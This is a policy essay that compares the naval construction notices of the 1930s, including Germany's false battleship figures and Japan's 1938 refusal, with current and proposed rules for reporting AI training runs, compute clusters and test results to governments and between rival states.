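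Beyond the Polish guarantee, Germany and Britain had a more basic disagreement about whether notices require confidence between governments. If Germany was right that they do, notices are available mainly to countries that have little need of them. The British view is more useful because it lets rivals exchange notices, but they need some reason to believe what a hostile government sends. Britain had no reliable way to check the Bismarck's displacement, and the figure it had was wrong by 6,700 tons.

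### Why Japan refused

Japan had turned down the exchange from the start. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported to Washington how the Japanese Navy Minister had defended this to party politicians on 15 December 1936. According to the Japanese press, the minister said that publishing plans for future years would damage national security and drag Japan into a naval competition that it could not afford. (The cable also has him objecting that the London treaty did not require full disclosure of each country's defence plans. This sits oddly with the rest, and something may have gone wrong in translation.)

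He and the Japanese navy thought that disclosure led to arms races, whereas the British blamed secrecy. Either can be true, depending on whether the facts are more or less alarming than what rivals already suspect. A country with a modest programme gains by publishing it. But Japan was preparing to build the largest battleships in the world, and a truthful notice would have given the United States four months' warning before work began. Japanese naval officers made a similar argument in April 1938, when they told the news agency Domei that a country with a weaker navy could not do without secrecy.

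Grew thought Japan's refusal might not be final and that nothing would be lost by asking frankly what it intended. Early in 1937 the British government tried this on the narrower question of gun size. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and Britain planned to tell Japan that it must decide whether to be the only power opposed. Japan did not accept, so the limit became 16 inches under the 1936 treaty.

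On 4 November 1937 Japan laid the keel of the Yamato. Its standard displacement was between 62,000 and 64,000 tons, depending on the reference book, and its main guns had a calibre of 18.1 inches. Japan was not a party to the treaty and broke no promise by building it.

### The question of February 1938

Three months later, on 5 February 1938, the British, French and American ambassadors in Tokyo delivered notes asking Japan directly. Two days later Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of Japanese battleships and cruisers above the treaty limits, according to Hansard. An MP mentioned 43,000 tons, and Time reported a rumour of 46,000.

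The British note, as printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), gave Japan until 20 February to reply. If Japan did not reply, or replied without the information and assurances Britain wanted, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or acquiring ships beyond the limits, or had authorised them. Britain would then consult the other treaty powers and resume its freedom to build.

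On 10 February a Japanese spokesman named Noda complained that giving the information would bind Japan to limits on the types of ship it could build, while other countries would use a refusal as a pretext to expand, according to a report in Papers Past. Two days later Japan refused. Its reply, summarised in Papers Past's *Naval Building*, said that it was illogical to assume Japan must be exceeding the limits because it did not supply information, and that it had signed no treaty requiring it to do so. Japan would discuss disarmament only if limits on the total size of navies came first. It also pointed out that Britain had begun a colossal building programme of its own. On 14 February Eden told MPs that Japan had declined even to consult about future limits on the size and guns of ships, according to Hansard.

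Japan had a fair point that its refusal to disclose its plans revealed very little about its ships. It had been refusing since 1936 and might have continued even if every ship had been within the limits. Pride was another reason to refuse. Japanese naval circles called the notes an affront, and Grew had warned that the government in Tokyo could not be seen to give way to foreign pressure over its navy.

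Japan could easily have given the treaty powers private assurances, but it did not. The Japanese ambassador in London went to the Foreign Office on his own initiative and asked what assurances would satisfy them. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reported the provisional British answer on 1 March. Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and had no present intention of building ships outside the limits. It would also have to give maximum tonnages and gun calibres for each type, and promise due warning if it changed its mind. The Foreign Office saw no objection to giving Japan similar information in return. Parliament would have to be told that the assurances were satisfactory, but the figures could remain confidential.

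These terms did not provide for inspection. Britain would have settled for a confidential statement, and Japan could have sent a false one, as Germany was then doing. Japan never gave the assurances, and Noda's remark suggests a reason, since he assumed Japan would have to keep to any limits it stated. It is harder to say why Germany felt free to lie in a similar position, though it may have expected nobody to find out.

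### From the refusal to the new limit

The treaty powers disagreed about what the refusal had proved. Cambon, a French diplomat, told the British and Americans that France had been unable to confirm that Japan was building ships above 35,000 tons. He asked them to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect the countries still following it, which he said included Germany.

In Washington, Hull had the same difficulty with the evidence, and on 8 March he said that using the escalator clause was open to serious objection. He argued instead that Japan's refusal itself affected American security. That reasoning would have suited Article 26 better, but Hull wanted no new upper limit on ship size or guns, and only the escalator clause offered that.

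The British also had reasons to draw a quick conclusion. At the meeting Johnson described, their representatives said it would probably be desirable to invoke the clause without delay and hold any discussion with Japan during the three months before it took effect. Noda's complaint about a pretext had some basis, since both navies had an interest in larger battleships and the refusal gave them a legal way to build them.

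On 1 April 1938 Britain and the United States published the notes in which they invoked the clause. Britain relied on inference to fill the gap in the evidence. According to the summary of its note in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain had received reports of oversized Japanese ships and Japan had refused a formal request to deny them, so Britain had "no alternative" but to regard the reports as substantially correct. The American note used similar terms but covered guns as well as tonnage. Britain also sent similar messages to Germany and the Soviet Union, with which it had separate agreements.

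France did not invoke the clause. It said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that figure. Germany was already building the Bismarck and the Tirpitz, at 41,700 tons each, so the condition had been met, but France apparently did not know it. This is the clearest sign that the false notices made a practical difference. France might well have hesitated to build larger ships because of the cost, but it was deciding on the basis of a wrong figure, and the correct one would have released it from its promise.

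The three powers then used the consultation period to negotiate. The British did not want to go above 42,500 tons, but American planners wanted bigger ships. On 30 June all three signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons (State Department, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*, 1938). Britain and Germany amended their own agreement the same day.

### Failure, partial success, or a lucky inference

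Germany provides the best argument that the notices failed. It sent false particulars for at least four battleships, Britain did not publicly challenge them, and captured files revealed the truth after the war. But this is stronger evidence against notices without checks than against the four-month wait, which was almost untested because Germany completed no battleship that it had laid down after accepting the rule. Still, the wait gave Britain no protection against false particulars, since sending them four months early would not have made them accurate.

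It is harder to show that the notices worked among countries that wanted them to. Britain, France and the United States handled the 1938 departure from the old limit in an orderly way. They told each other what they planned, gave Germany and the Soviet Union the same news, and set a new limit instead of abandoning limits altogether. Much of that came from the consultation procedure and the three countries' friendly relations. The notices probably helped by making it normal to ask a foreign navy what it was building, but no British or American official quoted here credited them with removing a particular fear.

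The British and American governments read Japan's refusal correctly, but they were also lucky, because they already had reports of large ships. Without those reports, the refusal would have meant much less. They still lacked what they most needed to know, the ships' tonnage and guns, which a truthful notice would have given. The reports put the ships at 43,000 or 46,000 tons, and the new limit of 45,000 tons roughly matched them, but the Yamato displaced at least 62,000. If Japan had been refusing on principle while building 35,000-ton ships, the same reasoning would have led the treaty powers to escalate against a threat that did not exist.

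The two countries also faced very different consequences. Japan openly refused, and within two months Britain and the United States had invoked the escalator clause against it. Germany gave false figures and received public assurances of its good conduct. A government that watched both cases could reasonably conclude that sending a false notice was safer than sending none, at least when the falsehood was small enough that a foreign naval attaché would not notice it.

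Even the German lie shows that the notices had some influence on the government that sent them. The navy could have refused to answer, as Japan did. Instead it adjusted the declared draught as well as the tonnage, and in February 1938 it was choosing a false displacement for the H class based on what other navies were likely to announce. Its planners wanted to appear to comply, so they kept the declared figures within bounds while the ships' actual design displacement grew to 56,200 tons.

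## What must AI developers already report to their own governments?

The governments that exchanged naval notices knew about the ships they announced because they had ordered them. Companies make the leading AI models, mostly with private money, so a government can announce a training run only if the company tells it first.

Until recently, companies rarely had to report to their governments. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that governments used to learn of a new model when its maker announced it publicly, unless the company chose to tell them earlier. The rule closest to the naval practice was American and lasted less than fifteen months. Of the current rules in the table, only the European Union's can require a company to report a training run before it starts, and even that rule does not guarantee advance notice.

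| Rule | Trigger | What the company provides | When | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Model above 1e26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | Current and planned training, security measures, test results; location and power of clusters | On an ongoing basis, including plans | US government, through the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
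| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Run above 1e26 operations, or a very large cluster | Plans for the next six months, then answers to questions | Every quarter | Commerce Department | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Model above 1e25 FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will be met | European Commission | Applies since August 2025 |
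| California's SB 53 | Model above 1e26 operations | Safety incidents; from large companies, also summaries of risks from internal use | Usually within 15 days of discovering an incident; summaries normally every three months | State emergency office | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | State government | Takes effect January 2027 |
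| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Public service able to influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Around public launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since August 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Classified threshold for cyber capability | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | US government | Voluntary |
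| White House Accord (2026) | Frontier models of the companies that signed | Nothing to the government | No deadlines | Each company's own board | Voluntary |

### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register 2023, section 4.2). The companies had to disclose "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training these models. They also had to report who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected the parameters and the training process from attackers, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. Until the government issued guidance on testing, these had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop,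 could find and exploit software flaws, or might copy itself.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, meaning a set of machines networked to work together, had to report its location and total computing power. The order therefore covered training runs, compute and capabilities, the three things a government might want to announce to a rival.

A company could not always know in advance whether the order applied to it. According to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a dual-use foundation model had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well at tasks that posed a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. Nobody can establish these capabilities before training the model, so the order relied on a compute threshold until Commerce chose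 a better test. The threshold was 1e26 operations, or 1e23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order was carelessly worded on advance notice, the point that matters most here. It required companies to report planned training, but its threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 1e26 operations. Read literally, the order did not cover a company's plans for its first run of that size, because the company did not yet have a model above the threshold. The order was plainly meant to include such plans, and the Commerce Department later fixed the problem by applying the threshold to the run.

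The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 1e20 operations per second in a single data centre. That is about 100,000 H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 1e15 operations per second. A cluster at that maximum would perform 1e26 operations in just under twelve days, though real runs are slower because chips never sustain their theoretical speed. But 16,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, a realistic rate for a large run, could perform as many operations in about six months, and their owner would not have had to report the cluster. The government therefore could not have used the cluster reports to check that companies were declaring all their runs.

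The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The companies would also have to obtain the same information from their foreign resellers. The Washington Treaty had similarly required governments to report warships that their yards built for countries outside the treaty. Under the proposed cloud rules, however, the information would go only to the US government, which could learn about another country's training runs without asking that country's government.

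### Quarterly reports of planned runs

Commerce began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if it planned to carry out a training run above 1e26 operations, or acquire a very large cluster, within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing from an answer, and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing the bureau.

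Commerce's proposal would often have given the government early warning of a training run, but not always. A company that decided on 1 April to start a run on 1 October would have reported it by 15 April, more than five months ahead. A company that decided on 16 April to start on 1 July could have waited until the next deadline, 15 July, two weeks after the run began. The bureau might then have waited another month or more for the details. The 1936 naval treaty prevented such late notice by requiring a four-month wait, but Commerce proposed no waiting period.

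Belfield notes that companies plan and review the largest runs extensively beforehand, so late notices for these would probably have been uncommon. He thought sharing the plans with a government would add little work. The bureau's estimates support this view, as it expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all large, and to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

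The proposal also counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, following industry convention, so a company could not halve its total by counting the pair as one. It defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning as well as pre-training. Its definition of a cluster required a faster network than the 2023 order did, but no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting a cluster by dividing it between two linked buildings.

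This system was not designed to inform other countries. The bureau said the government needed the information to judge whether American industry could supply the armed forces with reliable AI. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the government inspect a company's records and premises. The government could therefore have checked what companies reported, much as the Admiralty could check British shipbuilders. But the same law barred it from disclosing the answers unless the President determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. The President would apparently have had to make that finding before passing a company's plans to a rival government.

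Commerce had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office. The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from NIST, the US standards agency. Commerce had sent companies a mandatory survey under section 4.2, so that section does not fit the description in a news agency report in Aletihad (2026), which says the order relied heavily on voluntary commitments.

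In September 2024, Belfield treated notice of planned runs as the first stage of a much stricter system. Companies would later submit a risk assessment before each frontier run, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval, as they do for a rocket launch. A government could enforce this by allowing only compliant companies to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Four months later, the United States had abandoned the notice stage.

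### Europe's two-week notice

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, but it must still notify the Commission.

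The second of these dates can produce an advance notice. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing power before training, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said developers should estimate a model's total compute before they start a large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 1e25, the two-week notification period begins.

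Suppose a developer settles its plans on 1 March for a run that starts on 1 June. The Commission should receive notice by 15 March, eleven weeks ahead. If the developer starts on 5 March instead, the notice can lawfully arrive ten days into the run, because the Act imposes no waiting period. The amount of warning therefore depends on how long the developer takes between deciding and starting. The notice need only contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, which is much less than the fifteen particulars a government had to send about a warship.

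The duty applies to companies that put models on the European market, even if they train them elsewhere. In principle, the Commission could therefore learn about an American company's next large run before any American agency did. Its picture of American AI would still be incomplete, because the Act excludes AI made exclusively for military or national security purposes, and a company can avoid the duty by keeping a model off the European market. The Act's lower threshold also covers more models than the American order did, and a fixed threshold becomes less informative as training methods improve.

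### State laws and Chinese filings

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies the old American threshold of 1e26 operations and counts the compute a developer uses for later modifications. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models, but only after the company has trained them.

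New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require notice of a planned training run either. Federal legislation could also limit both laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes Trump's December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some of those laws.

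China regulates services offered to the public. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures set no compute threshold and exempt research that is not offered to the public in China. A company could therefore carry out a very large training run without having to file anything under these measures until it prepared to launch a product.

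### What the US government receives now

The US government now focuses on models close to release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluate new models before the public could use them (*Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to develop classified tests of cyber capability and choose a level above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask the government whether a model under development met that level. They could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly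 does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Capability is a better guide to danger than compute, and the government can examine the model instead of relying on the developer's description. But testing can't begin until there is a model to test. An official who first sees a model a month before its release had no advance notice of the training run that produced it, and may get none of the run that will produce its successor. The classified threshold would also be awkward if governments exchanged notices, because a rival could not tell what the absence of a notice meant.

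Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a more cautious policy. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, doubts that the arrangement is voluntary. It says the administration reportedly completed the framework for developers in early August but declined to publish it. In June the administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The center regards this as an implicit threat to other developers. If so, Washington may be able to obtain more than the order formally entitles it to. But companies that report under pressure have no common deadline or list of what to report, and other governments would find it hard to know what those companies had told Washington.

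### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

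All of these reports stay within the company or between the company and the auditor it has hired. The quoted clauses do not require a company to tell the government when it plans a run, how much compute it will use or what its auditor found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and according to the text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

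The Accord could still make a later reporting rule easier to introduce. A company that monitors its models during training and has an outsider check the monitoring will have better records than one that does not. A government could ask for those records, but the Accord does not require anyone to hand them over.

### Authority in Beijing, expertise in Washington

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 Project Syndicate column, that neither Washington nor Beijing currently gets the information from its companies that the two governments' planned channel for AI incidents would need. In the United States, they say, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states require incident reports, but the federal bills have stalled. The Accord does not require companies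 to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone to use them.

They also doubt that the US government could properly examine much of what it received. They cite figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Yet the American testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

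In their account, China has the opposite problem. The government has broad power over technology companies, and the Cyberspace Administration recently required safety testing, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But several ministries and agencies share oversight, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records.

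Lee and Hedlin propose reforms to address incidents. They want the United States to require testing of frontier models and to have an industry body or government agency choose and pay the auditors. They want China to divide the work clearly among its agencies and give evaluators enough computing power. Both governments would learn much more about finished models and accidents under these reforms, but a company could comply with all of them without disclosing its next training run.

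Their argument about expertise matters less for a simple notice of a run. An agency needs skilled staff to judge whether a model can design a weapon, but hardly any to receive a start date, a location and an estimated number of FLOP. The Chinese government could probably order its companies to supply those figures. In 2024 the US government collected information about planned training through a mandatory survey, and expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. It would now have to restore a legal duty to report or rely on companies to cooperate. Until then, an American notice could leave out a run simply because the government did not know about it.

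## What would governments tell each other about AI?

Even if the American and Chinese governments knew about every large training run their companies were planning, they would still have to decide what to tell each other. Researchers have proposed several kinds of report, most of which would support a further control, such as a ban on the largest runs or compulsory safety tests. Only a few would work as notices alone. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to open a dialogue. As officials have described them, these steps don't require either government to announce a training run.

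The table compares the main proposals and lists the agreed channel in the last row. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which appears here as the MIRI draft.

| Proposal | What is in the report | To whom, and when | What others check | After a breach | Limit on training |
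|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daley's reference case | Runs above a set size | Before the run; records of chip use go to a joint secretariat | Records against chip inventories; sites, on suspicion | Steps the parties settle in advance | None on size, but no undeclared or unmonitored runs |
| MIRI draft: runs | Code, data and estimated FLOP | International technical body, before the run | Inspectors approve the run on site | From closer monitoring to sanctions and force | Ban above 1e24 FLOP |
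| MIRI draft: chips | Clusters above 16 H100s | Same body, every 90 days | Sites and records | As for runs | Supports the ban |
| MIRI draft: interim stage | Large runs and releases; yearly account of major systems | The US and China tell each other | Nothing yet | Nothing specified | None at this stage |
| Conditional safety treaty | Customers' use of compute | Cloud companies tell an authority; no date | Safety institutes test models during development | Governments pause development | Only if testers find unacceptable risk |
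| Belfield: runs | Companies' planned runs | Allied safety institutes, before the run | Company documents, later data centres | Eventually, no advanced chips | None on size; approval may come later |
| Belfield: chips | Chip transfers; summaries on data centres | Registry and allied governments | Random audits, later | Eventually, no advanced chips | None on size |
| US–China channel | Serious incidents | Each other, promptly | Not public | Not public | None |

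### Declaring a run to a rival

Daley's agreement would let the United States and China train models of any size, provided they declared the largest runs and accepted monitoring. The 1936 naval treaty likewise barred undeclared ships, but the naval powers trusted each other to report their programmes accurately, whereas Daley's agreement would require verification. AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A secretariat governed by both countries would receive specified parts of those records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches mattered and how to respond, for example by adding inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

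Daley wants these checks to take place during a run. If the secretariat discovers a secret run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other country learns about the run but gets no warning. He argues that better monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach, because it exposes more secrets.

He leaves the details of the notice open, including the threshold, the contents of a declaration and how far ahead it must arrive. That is reasonable for a case meant to test ideas about verification. He says a real agreement would need more than two countries. Otherwise an American or Chinese company might train its model on chips in a third country that hadn't agreed to give notice.

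The MIRI draft would require much more, especially in its published form. Under Article IV of the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, the agency normally keeps its reports of runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP to itself. In the published version, the agency gives Washington and Beijing information about declared runs, so each would learn about the other's.

Suppose a Chinese company wanted to train a model with 5e23 FLOP under the published version. China would first report the run to the technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and training could not start until both sides had approved it in writing. The American side could refuse, and the text sets no deadline for its decision. During training, the company could make only small changes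 that the technical body had approved beforehand. The 1936 naval treaty was much less strict about changes after construction began.

Each government would learn little from these reports about models as large as those its rival already had. The draft bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP, so nobody would declare one unless the technical body had granted an exception. According to the draft's commentary, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had already taken 3e24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 1e24 by the middle of 2025.

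MIRI's researchers accept this because they think a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone, whichever country built it. On that view, advance notice of a run is of little use to a government that can't stop the run. Daley is concerned with strategic surprise. Notice is more useful against that danger, because a government that learns of a rival's run can speed up its own work or strengthen its defences. Whether notice without a cap is worth having therefore depends largely on how a government sees the danger.

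Under the draft, a government suspected of filing a false report or failing to file one must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can order more monitoring, make the government give up chips, or call for sanctions. But the Council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft also lets a country act alone, as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. It could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The Council would review the action afterwards. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender its large clusters before leaving the treaty.

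In 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviewed earlier proposals and recommended its own treaty, which takes a middle course and would not ban runs by size. National AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would examine each model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development, and governments would have to pause the work if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The institutes would struggle to schedule these tests without hearing about a run early, so the plan implies some notice to the developer's own government. Its recommendations do not include notice to other governments before training starts.

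Under the same recommendations, cloud companies would report how much compute their customers had used. These reports would cover training runs already under way or finished, and might not include developers that trained in their own data centres.

The review also shows that the earlier proposals set very different thresholds. One treaty proposal would regulate runs above 1e21 FLOP, others chose 1e23 and 1e24, and the campaign group PauseAI chose 1e25. Sixteen H100s would reach the lowest of these in less than a day and the highest in about twenty years. A low threshold is the cautious choice for a safety rule, but in an exchange of notices it would make the few runs that rivals cared about hard to find among reports of routine ones.

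None of these proposals requires a declaration a fixed number of days before a run. The closest is the thirty-day limit in the website version, but it applies to the agency's answer. The naval powers settled on 120 days. Without a minimum notice period, a government could send its notice the evening before a run.

### Notices as a first step

During the Cold War, governments often promised to announce an activity without promising to limit it, and they called this a confidence-building measure. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for instance, the governments of Europe and North America agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The purpose was to keep an exercise from looking like the start of an invasion.

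An appendix to the MIRI draft follows this tradition and describes how countries might reach the full treaty in stages. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would also start tracking chips and declare some of what they found. In the second stage, they would tell each other in advance about major training runs and releases above agreed thresholds. Once a year, they would exchange confidential accounts of their most consequential systems, covering each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres. They would not have to disclose the models' parameters or algorithms.

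This second stage is the closest of these proposals to the naval practice. It pairs a confidential yearly document with a separate notice before each large project, and it doesn't limit what either country trains. It has no inspections or penalties, although the two countries would be working on verification methods. An important difference is that the yearly naval programme listed ships a government intended to build, while the yearly AI document would describe existing systems, so only the separate notices would reveal plans.

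The appendix covers the notices in a few lines and gives no threshold, deadline or list of details to report about a run. It presents the whole sequence as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The two countries would begin negotiating the ban in the third stage, and that prospect could make the second stage harder to accept. A government that wanted to keep training larger models could complain, as Japan's spokesman did in 1938, that supplying information would tie it to limits it had rejected.

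In 2024, Belfield expected a more informal exchange among safety institutes. One institute might tell another, "Company X told us that they intend to begin training on the 1st September." That sentence would be enough to serve as advance notice, though it gives only the company and the date, not the size or purpose of the training run. Passing it on would take almost no effort if the company agreed or the law allowed it.

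The network he had in mind consisted of the United States, the European Union and nine other countries, most of them American allies. He hoped it would become an agency, but thought China would probably stay outside it because of hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to American controls on chip exports, and Western fears of espionage. The notices would therefore pass mainly between friendly governments, as the British, French and American naval notices did.

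Belfield would introduce oversight gradually. At first the agency would only check whether companies had published the safety documents they had promised. Remote monitoring of data centres would follow, and inspections might come much later. He points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for his proposal, had existed for thirteen years before governments agreed on its standard terms for inspecting nuclear sites.

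### Chips and data centres

The MIRI draft's compute rules cover any linked group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every government would have to gather these clusters into facilities open to monitoring and send the technical body a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected.

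A government would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips within the country or abroad. The move would need the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch it. The 1936 treaty's nearest equivalent required four months' notice before a government bought a finished warship, but nobody else had to consent.

The draft's commentary cites the naval notices as a precedent for this register. It notes that the powers of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships and promised to notify each other when they replaced them. The precedent fits the idea of declaring what one owns, but the Washington Treaty listed only seventy ships by name, while a register of chips could need more than 100,000 entries for a single large data centre. To keep the register manageable, the commentary suggests starting with the few sites that hold more than 100,000 chips and adding smaller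 ones later.

China would find it particularly hard to fill in the register honestly. MIRI's researchers estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. The Chinese government would have to find these chips, which Chinese buyers obtained in violation of American export controls, and then declare them to a body whose governing council includes the United States. An amnesty for past smuggling might help, but the register article does not offer one.

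Belfield would start with the companies that make and sell the chips. Each advanced AI chip would have its own identification number, and a registry would track it from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The burden on the rest of the electronics industry would be small, since by his estimate these chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

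Alongside the registry, allied governments would exchange summaries of the data centres and large cloud computing jobs in their territory. These summaries would be notices in the strict sense, because they would tell each government roughly how much compute the others had without restricting its use. Belfield suggests that officials and companies first meet to decide what the summaries should contain.

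The registry is also meant to keep chips away from countries that do not join. Auditors would check it at random, and if a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Eventually the members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any country without approved safety rules. Belfield expects this to work because new chips overtake old ones so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. The threat is weaker against China, which already faced controls on the best American chips when he wrote. He replies that his scheme would at least offer China a way to earn back access.

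The MIRI draft's list of things governments could do at once includes a far more modest step, in which countries with substantial AI industries tell each other where their large data centres are. According to the draft's commentary, intelligence agencies probably know this already. The exchange would therefore give away few secrets, but the recipients would also learn little, and its main value would be as practice.

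### Test results and warnings

The proposals for sharing information about capabilities mostly concern finished or partly trained models, and they differ over who should carry out the tests.

Belfield expected safety institutes to share their results with partner governments in confidence and perhaps to publish edited versions. As a partial precedent, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a warning that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because those tests require security clearances and access to the inside of the model. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. That may be good enough between allies, but a rival would be in Britain's position when Germany supplied the Bismarck's displacement,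 relying on a figure from the government with the most reason to adjust it.

Under the MIRI draft, officials of the technical body would run the tests themselves. This would make the results more credible, but other governments would see less of them. Their officials might learn which tests were run and receive a summary, but could not examine another country's model without its owner's permission. The head of the technical body could release more if this seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The tests are mainly meant to show whether the compute thresholds need to change.

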